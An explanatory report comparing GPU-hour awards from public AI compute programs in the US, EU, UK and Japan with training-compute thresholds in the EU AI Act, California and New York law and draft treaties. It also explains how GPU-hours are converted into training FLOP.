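# How awards from public AI compute programs compare with frontier training thresholds

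## GPU-hours, awards and training thresholds

Public AI compute programs give researchers and companies free or subsidised time on government-funded supercomputers. Four prominent ones are the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in the United States, the AI Factories of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in the United Kingdom, and the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) in Japan. All four allocate time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI models, mostly by the hour.

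Legislators and treaty drafters instead define "frontier" training, meaning the largest and most expensive training runs, by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, California and New York set theirs at 10^26, and some proposals for an international treaty go lower. Because awards are measured in GPU-hours and thresholds in operations, an award of 500,000 hours can't be compared directly with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

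### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A neural network's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, whatever the chips and however long the run. A developer who keeps 100 Nvidia H100 chips busy for ten months uses roughly 10^24 FLOP, as does one who keeps 1,000 of them busy for one month.

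FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. People confuse it with FLOP, a total, because vendors often write speeds as "exaflops". OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026) gives the Japanese machine's peak as 6.22 exaflops, which means 6.22 x 10^18 FLOP every second with 16-bit numbers. With the more precise 32-bit numbers, the peak drops to 3.0 exaflops. The total for a training run is the peak speed multiplied by the seconds the machine runs, then reduced because no training run keeps a chip at its peak.

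A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it is used. An hour on a slow chip counts the same as an hour on a fast one. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, offered 2 million GPU-hours in a single call across two machines, one with Nvidia chips and the other with Intel chips, without distinguishing between them. EuroHPC's machines also vary, with older Nvidia A100s in Italy, AMD chips in Finland and newer Nvidia models in Spain and Germany.

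The number of FLOP in a GPU-hour depends on the chip and how close to peak speed it runs. The chips that matter most here are the Nvidia H100, H200 and GH200 ("H100-class" for short). At 40% of peak speed, one of these chips performs about 1.4 x 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours and 10^26 takes about 70 million.

Some programs count in node-hours instead. A node is one server, and a node-hour covers all the GPUs in it, so the number of GPU-hours in a node-hour varies by machine. Voyager, a San Diego system that Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists among the pilot's resources, has eight AI accelerators in each training node, so one node-hour there equals eight accelerator-hours. EuroHPC uses both units. It allocates time to companies in GPU-hours, while EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative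 EU Projects* (2025) lists its resources in node-hours. Reading node-hours as GPU-hours understates an award several times over.

### Awards, ceilings, budgets and capacity

An award is the computing time a program grants to one project, usually with an end date and no money. Program documents and press releases tend to include four other figures near it, and an example with a hypothetical machine makes them easier to tell apart.

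Suppose a university runs a public supercomputer with 1,000 H100s, four to a server. It opens a call for proposals offering 2 million GPU-hours, and each project can request up to 400,000. Reviewers pick 18 projects. Two get the full 400,000 GPU-hours each, four get 150,000 each, and twelve get 50,000 each.

The ceiling in this example, the most that one project may request under the published rules, is 400,000 GPU-hours. The call budget, which all the winners share, is 2 million. The typical award, measured by the median, is 50,000. The mean is about 111,000 because two large projects took 40% of the hours. The median is therefore the better guide, but some programs publish only the total and the number of projects, so only the mean can be calculated.

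Capacity is what the machine could deliver if every GPU ran all year: 1,000 GPUs times 8,760 hours, or 8.76 million GPU-hours.

| Quantity (invented machine) | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical award (median) | 50,000 | 7 x 10^22 | 0.7% |
| Ceiling | 400,000 | 5.6 x 10^23 | 5.6% |
| Call budget | 2,000,000 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 28% |
| Capacity for one year | 8,760,000 | 1.2 x 10^25 | 123% |

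The largest figure is 175 times the smallest. The machine's total capacity would put it above the EU's training threshold, but every project on it falls short by a factor of more than 17.

In the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed to applications in July 2026, a project could request up to 1.4 million GPU-hours from an indicative total budget of 8 million. The largest request converts to about 2 x 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, and the whole budget converts to about 1.1 x 10^25, just over it. Someone who mistook the budget for a single award would wrongly conclude that the UK was offering one project enough GPU time for a frontier training run. The budget had room for five projects of the largest size and part of a sixth.

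A project may receive fewer GPU-hours than it is allowed to request. In the UK call, projects compete for hours until the budget runs out, and the organisers award some of the places partly by lot. Call budgets are also usually smaller than a machine's capacity, since operators rarely put all of its time into open calls. EuroHPC, for example, allocates only the EU's share of the hours on its machines, and some host sites also sell time to paying customers.

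A project that spreads 1.4 million GPU-hours evenly over twelve months has about 160 GPUs running around the clock. That is a large number for a university group but a very small one compared with the clusters that leading companies use to train their models.

### The four programs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the NAIRR pilot, which began in January 2024. The pilot matches projects with time on other organizations' machines, including university and government supercomputers, commercial clouds and some unusual hardware. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators. It is open to researchers and educators at US institutions, including start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.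 The San Diego Supercomputer Center is setting up a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, using $35 million from NSF over five years.

EuroHPC is a legal and funding body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers together. By April 2026 it had procured 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories (EuroHPC JU, 2026). An AI Factory is a support organisation built around an AI-optimised supercomputer, though several still rely on older general-purpose machines. Axner (2026), in *EuroHPC AI Factories*, lists MareNostrum 5 in Spain, Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and MeluXina in Luxembourg as stand-ins while EuroHPC buys their replacements or upgrades. Computing time is free of charge (EuroHPC JU, *FAQs*), and companies and academics apply for it through separate calls.

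The UK's AIRR opened in July 2025. Its main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Its second site is Cambridge. In June 2026, the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* still listed Dawn there, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The government's *AI Research Resource* now lists the Cambridge machine as Zenith, which the university built with AMD and Dell. UKRI handles applications from academics, small companies and other UK organisations.

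Japan's ABCI is a single machine. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) operates it with money from the economy ministry. The current version, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs and has been in full operation since January 2025. Industry, academia and government use it, and national research institutes, universities and start-ups get priority. The OECD counts about 3,000 users since the first version opened in 2018.

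### Why compare awards with thresholds

A regulator enforcing a training threshold can start with the developers that report themselves, but finding those that don't is harder. A treaty inspector would more likely start by listing every large cluster and assessing whether each could be hosting a frontier run.

Public supercomputers would be on that list. If a single user had all of Isambard-AI, the machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks; ABCI 3.0 would need about seven. The newest European machines are larger still. An EU proposal published by the Council of the EU gives the most advanced AI Factories up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, and if those are H100-class chips, the full machine could pass 10^26 FLOP in about four months. (The proposal's drafters nonetheless considered machines of this size fit only for middle-range models.)

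An inspector also could not assume that the users do something other than train models. EuroHPC's call for scientists explicitly covers large language models. Researchers at AIST and the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed the Swallow series of Japanese language models on ABCI. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists "creating open-source foundation models" as a focus area for American applicants.

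These machines are big enough and their users do train models, so the remaining question is how the operator divides the time. An award limits how much computing one project can do. A group with 50,000 H100-class GPU-hours can put at most about 7 x 10^22 FLOP into a model at the usual efficiency, and will normally put in less because some of the hours go to tests, failed runs and using the finished model.

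Awards also produce records. AIRR applicants have to state the hours they want and name everyone who will use the machine. NAIRR project leaders file updates after one month and six months, then a final report, and the pilot expects them to publish their results. EuroHPC users must also submit a report. An inspector could easily review these records before any site visit, but they may not be good evidence.

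Most awards are far smaller than the thresholds. One percent of 10^25 FLOP is about 70,000 H100-class GPU-hours, and the routes that most newcomers and small companies use offer less than that, with 10,000 or 20,000 GPU-hours on the UK's two standing routes and 50,000 on EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

EuroHPC's Large Scale route is for companies that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, and its upper limit depends on the machine and on the date of the document. The Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) gives a maximum of 2.4 million GPU-hours. *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the call in the grants database Granted, gives 4,644,864 on MareNostrum 5. The higher figure converts to about 6.5 x 10^24 FLOP, roughly two-thirds of the EU's training threshold, and the lower one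 to about a third. Both figures are the most a company may request, and they don't show that any company has received that much.

No published ceiling or award in the four programs' AI routes comes near 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that total would take about 70 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million in a year if every chip ran nonstop for one project.

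## What the legal and treaty thresholds count

Lawmakers who set a training threshold must also decide which operations count and which developers must count them. The EU has the most detailed rules on both points. American lawmakers set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's and wrote much shorter definitions. The strictest treaty proposal would ban training starting at a tenth of the EU's threshold.

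### The EU's lines at 10^25 and 10^23

The AI Act's training thresholds apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP.

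The provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has it developed and then puts it on the EU market, takes on four extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of the current legal text, has the full wording. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

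The Commission can make exceptions to the 10^25 threshold in both directions. A provider whose model is above it may argue, using benchmark results or forecasts, that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

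These procedures come from the Act and from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets and will enforce the Act. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will meet it, so the duty can begin before training ends. The Commission reasons that developers allocate computing resources before a large run and can therefore estimate the total in advance. It expects them to make the estimate before pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data that gives a model its general abilities. The two weeks begin if the estimate is above 10^25; otherwise, the provider must keep tracking its compute use for as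 long as it develops the model. A notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, and is part of an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model meets the test if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. Using 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-class GPU-hours. The provider of such a model must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model under a genuinely open licence doesn't have to produce the first two, unless the model has systemic risk.

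The Commission derived 10^23 FLOP from the Act's preamble, which describes models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and were trained on a large amount of data. It preferred compute to a parameter count because compute usually rises in proportion to both model size and the amount of data. It estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 x 10^22 to 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP, and only one fell below 10^23. The model that used the most compute had only a billion parameters and took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s.

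The Commission's consultation draft set a lower threshold. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its small example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. Public compute programs mostly serve such groups, so the change put some of those groups' typical work below the threshold.

A model can also exceed 10^23 FLOP without being general-purpose. The Commission puts a chess model, a weather model and a speech transcriber, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, outside the rules because each does only a narrow set of tasks. Scientists who use a public supercomputer for weather modelling would have no duties under this part of the Act, even with an award ten times the 10^23 threshold.

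### Universities and consortia as providers

A university can be a provider under the Act, which defines the term to cover any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", whether it sells the model or gives it away. But the university must place the model on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

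A university group that uses an award of 400,000 GPU-hours to train a language model would spend 5.6 x 10^23 FLOP, well over the lower threshold. If it publishes a paper but doesn't release the model, it has no duties as a provider. Its position is less clear if it publishes the model. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository for direct download as placing a model on the market, but it also calls for a case-by-case assessment, which would consider whether the university's release is a commercial activity.

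Consortia often use European machines. When several organisations develop a model together and put it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may treat the consortium as the provider instead. The threshold applies to the model, so all the partners' training compute for it counts towards one total.

### What goes into the EU total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether it has systemic risk, they count cumulative compute, which is all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

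Cumulative compute includes pre-training and fine-tuning, the later and usually smaller rounds of training that specialise or improve the model. It also includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data with another model, provided the data are not publicly accessible. The compute for discarded data counts too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 is included.

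The Commission leaves out several other uses:

- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned
- the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
- the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a new model, a technique called distillation
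- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access

The difference between the two definitions can be substantial for an award. Suppose a project receives 1 million H100-class GPU-hours, equivalent to 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP. It uses 600,000 hours for pre-training, 50,000 for fine-tuning, 100,000 for generating private synthetic data, 200,000 for exploratory runs and 50,000 for evaluation. In the cumulative total that it compares with 10^25 FLOP, the provider counts pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, which take 750,000 hours or about 1.05 x 10^24 FLOP. For the 10^23 test, the provider counts only pre-training and fine-tuning, which take 650,000 hours or about 9.1 x 10^23 FLOP.

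The total can also be larger than the award. When a developer merges several models or starts from existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters), the cumulative total includes the compute used to produce those weights. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so two years of fine-tuning after release would add to the total.

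Providers may estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 x 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 x 10^25, just over the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so training with less precise numbers doesn't reduce the total.

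### The one-third rule for modified models

Many projects take a model that somebody else has released and train it further, on a new language or a specialised subject. Under the guidelines, an organisation that does this becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. It chose a proportion over a fixed number because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute with a large model than with a small one.

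If the original developer hasn't published the model's training compute and the modifier can't estimate it, the modifier uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP, or 24,000 H100-class GPU-hours. A company that received the full 50,000 GPU-hours on EuroHPC's Fast Lane route and used them all to modify such a model would exceed that figure, even though the award is too small to train a new model past 10^23 FLOP.

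For a model with systemic risk, a third of the threshold is about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, or 2.4 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the lower of the two published maximums for EuroHPC's Large Scale route. A company that uses more compute than this to modify such a model becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, with the duty to notify and all the duties that follow. A new model would need three times as much compute to reach the threshold. The higher maximum, about 6.5 x 10^24 FLOP, is just under a third of the compute used to train a 2 x 10^25 FLOP model. So even with the largest award, a company could trigger the rule only by modifying systemic-risk models trained with compute near the bottom of the range, or ones whose training compute it could neither learn nor estimate.

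The Commission thinks few modifications currently meet the test. It wrote the rule mainly for the future, because it expects developers to use more compute to modify models. The modifier's documentation duties cover only the modification.

### Whether the Commission has changed the numbers

The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models above it, with roughly 2 x 10^25 FLOP of training compute by outside estimates. The Act's drafters considered cumulative compute a relevant measure of the capabilities that worried them, and they expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

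Governments and experts have been asking for a revision of the EU threshold since at least mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the classification.

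The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

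The EU's 10^25 threshold has not changed. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to give organisations more time on high-risk AI systems, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Eduverse's copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, describes the first enforcement actions and the panel's future work but does not mention a new threshold. The 10^23 threshold would be easier to change because it exists only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise without a delegated act.

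### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy. It required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, in keeping with the order's concern about biological weapons.

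The order also required companies, individuals and organisations to report any cluster in one data center that was capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines. A university could therefore have had to report its supercomputer, but only if it was much faster than ABCI 3.0, which peaks at about a sixteenth of the threshold speed.

The order did not explain how 10^26 was derived, and its numbers were interim, applying only until the Commerce Department defined its own. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised its reporting rule.

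California kept the same threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a broadly trained general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, which the EU counts explicitly.

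SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. The definition does not exempt universities, but a university group that used a public award to fine-tune somebody else's frontier model would not become a frontier developer, because it would not meet the compute requirement. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

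Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a violation can cost them up to $1 million. The statute does not include a reason for choosing 10^26. Starting in 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

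New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but exempted academic research at accredited colleges and universities. It also covered some much cheaper models if their developers had distilled them from a frontier model, whereas the EU doesn't count the parent model's training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

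### Treaty proposals

No international treaty sets a training threshold, so the numbers here come from private organisations and researchers. The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that thinks AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and extend to as many other countries as possible.

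The draft sets two thresholds, both measured in total training FLOP. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval, and officials would monitor the run. Below 10^22, there would be no restriction on the size of a run. The draft would separately ban some research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep improving their models under the cap.

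The proposal gives two reasons for setting the ban so low: nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and a threshold that is too high would be far more harmful than one that is too low. It also cites the capability of existing models near the threshold, with estimates of about 4 x 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 x 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By the time any agreement takes effect, better algorithms and data will let developers get more out of 10^24 FLOP. Under the proposal, the parties could change both numbers during negotiations or afterwards.

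Under this draft, public compute programs would need approval for much of their ordinary work. The approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP is about 7,000 H100-class GPU-hours, and the smaller of the UK's two standing routes offers 10,000 GPU-hours. The ban would begin at about 700,000 GPU-hours, half of what a project could request in the UK's 2026 open access call.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored facility. By this report's conversion, 16 such chips would take about 19 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Isambard-AI has thousands of chips, so it would have to be a monitored facility whatever its users were doing.

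Other proposals would set a higher threshold. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model may run. He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while still allowing powerful tools that lack one of the three. The training cap equals about 700 million H100-class GPU-hours, which Isambard-AI would need more than 14 years to supply.

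The institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", with a government moratorium if companies would not agree. It didn't mention FLOP, but GPT-4's estimated training compute would put the threshold near 2 x 10^25 FLOP. The signatories chose GPT-4 because it was the strongest model available, and argued that developers should build stronger ones only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

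### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Legal status | What is counted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Presumption of systemic risk; notification within two weeks; testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
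| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Non-binding; guides enforcement | Compute that directly updates parameters | Model normally counts as general-purpose; documentation and copyright duties |
| One third of the original model's compute | European Commission guidelines | Non-binding; guides enforcement | Compute used for the modification | Modifier becomes the provider of the modified model |
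| 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequence models) | Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | Integer or floating-point operations used in training | Reports to the federal government |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Transparency and incident reports; a risk framework for developers with revenue above $500 million |
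| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Operations used in training | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Total training FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Total training FLOP | Ban |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's essay | Proposal | Total training FLOP | Ban |
| About 2 x 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4) | Future of Life Institute letter | Proposal from 2023 | Model power relative to GPT-4, with no FLOP count | Pause of at least six months |

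## Converting GPU-hours into training FLOP

Multiplying four numbers turns an award into training compute:

training FLOP = GPU-hours x 3,600 x peak FLOP/s x utilisation

Training FLOP is the product of GPU-hours, 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's peak FLOP/s, and utilisation. The program sets the GPU-hours. Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's rated top speed for the chip, and utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. For example, an Nvidia H100 peaks at 989 x 10^12 FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s). At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPU-hours on H100s yield 100,000 x 3,600 x 989 x 10^12 x 0.4, or about 1.4 x 10^23 FLOP.

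Nearly all the error in a conversion comes from the figures used for the chip's peak speed and utilisation. A chip has several peak speeds, depending on the numerical precision, and outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation.

### The Commission's version

The European Commission gives an equivalent formula, the hardware-based approach, in the annex to its guidelines. This multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run (together equal to GPU-hours times 3,600), their peak speed and their average utilisation. A developer that uses 500 chips in one month and 2,000 in the next calculates each month separately and adds the totals. If it mixes chip models, it uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

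The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation. At that rate an H100 performs about 1.8 x 10^18 FLOP in an hour, a quarter more than the 1.4 x 10^18 at 40%. The Commission allows a 30% error margin, so a provider that assumed 40% would stay within it as long as its true utilisation was between 28% and 52%.

Real runs vary more than that. A report by the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, puts the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. A provider that assumed 40% and achieved 20% would report twice its true total. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in them. A provider can measure its utilisation once a run has finished, but an outsider who knows only the size of an award can't.

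The annex also allows an architecture-based approach, which doesn't depend on the hardware. For most large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments a model is trained on). For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count.

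The JRC tested this shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gave 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 x 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Estimates from the two approaches differed more, by a factor of 1.4 on average, across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both.

The JRC recommends the hardware-based approach to regulators because it is simple, works with any training technique and doesn't require developers to disclose their designs. It also suits public supercomputers, whose operators know how many hours a project used and on which chips but may know nothing about the model. The architecture-based approach is still useful as a check, because anyone can work out the utilisation when a developer publishes its parameters, tokens and GPU-hours.

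### Why the base is 16-bit speed

Chips can store numbers in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise, but the JRC says that halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations per second.

Supercomputer operators have traditionally advertised 64-bit speed because many scientific simulations need the precision. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the Japanese machine's 64-bit peak as 415 x 10^15 FLOP/s. Using that figure instead of the 16-bit peak to convert an award would make the total 15 times too low.

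Published specifications sometimes omit the numerical precision of a peak speed. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives a peak of 125.9 x 10^15 FLOP/s for the H100 section of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, which has 1,456 chips. That is about 86 TFLOP/s per chip, less than a tenth of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the published peak is almost certainly for 64-bit arithmetic.

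Developers mostly train in 16-bit, at least in the runs they have described publicly, and the JRC describes it as the industry standard. A model trained in 32-bit performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same total FLOP, so most developers prefer 16-bit because it is faster.

Training in 8-bit could double the speed again. Since the Commission counts an operation the same at any precision, an H100 that kept 40% utilisation in 8-bit would perform about 2.8 x 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would then take 3.5 million GPU-hours instead of 7 million.

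The gain from 8-bit training can be much smaller in practice. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built Apertus, a family of open language models, on Alps, CSCS's public supercomputer. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they switched the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to 8-bit partway through training, which raised throughput by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per chip. After another 300 billion tokens, the model's errors had increased substantially, so the team went back to an earlier version and finished in 16-bit. The discarded training took about 9,500 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the UK's Gateway route offers a whole project.

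Later experiments by some of the same researchers made 8-bit training more stable by rearranging parts of the model, so an award could produce more FLOP in future than the 16-bit rate suggests. When a run mixes formats on the same chips, the JRC recommends using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overestimate the total.

### Peak speeds of the chips in public programs

The table uses 40% utilisation for every chip, so that only the hardware differs.

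| Chip | Where projects use it | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | FLOP per GPU-hour at 40% | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Leonardo (Italy); earlier ABCI | 312 | 4.5 x 10^17 | 22 million |
| AMD MI250X | LUMI (Finland) | about 380 | 5.5 x 10^17 | 18 million |
| Intel Max 1550 | Dawn (UK) | about 840 | 1.2 x 10^18 | 8.3 million |
| Nvidia H100 | MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 989 | 1.4 x 10^18 | 7.0 million |
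| Nvidia H200 | ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | about 1,000 | 1.4 x 10^18 | 7.0 million |
| Nvidia GH200 | Isambard-AI (UK) | about 990 | 1.4 x 10^18 | 7.0 million |
| AMD MI355X | Zenith (UK) | about 2,500 | 3.6 x 10^18 | 2.8 million |

The H100 speed is the one the Commission uses. The A100 and H200 speeds are ABCI's totals divided by its number of GPUs. The H200 result, 1,015 TFLOP/s, is slightly higher than the H100 speed, perhaps because ABCI's total includes its CPUs. The figures for the GH200 and for the AMD and Intel chips are the manufacturers' nominal ratings, rounded, and are the least certain in the table.

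The NAIRR pilot has no standard chip because its projects run on many organisations' machines, so each award needs its own conversion. For unusual hardware, a GPU-hour may not be a meaningful unit.

An hour on Zenith's chips is equivalent to about eight hours on an A100. A ceiling or award stated only in GPU-hours could therefore represent very different amounts of training, even within one program.

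### Why chips run below their peak

The JRC gives two main reasons why chips run below their peak speed. A chip can often calculate faster than it can move data through its memory, and some calculations must finish before others can start. Large runs also lose speed because thousands of chips have to exchange results and wait for each other.

On Alps, communication between GPUs became the main bottleneck for the larger, 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. The team tested the same workload on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. At 4,096, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, about 80% of what perfect scaling would have given, which implies about 900 tokens per second per GPU in the smallest test. These rates are about 33% and 41% of peak speed, so a small project might achieve better utilisation than a large one if its software is equally good.

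General-purpose public machines have further problems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Apertus training run shared a file system with unrelated scientific work, which sometimes slowed the supply of training data. Faulty drivers and an outdated Linux kernel crashed some servers, and another fault let leftover files fill memory that the GPUs needed. The engineers fixed or worked around these problems during the campaign with help from the manufacturers. They also sped up the run by shifting electrical power from the chips' memory to their processing cores. A less experienced team on the same machine would probably have achieved lower utilisation.

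To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of their FLOP counts, so utilisation for its purposes can be lower than the share of time a chip spends calculating.

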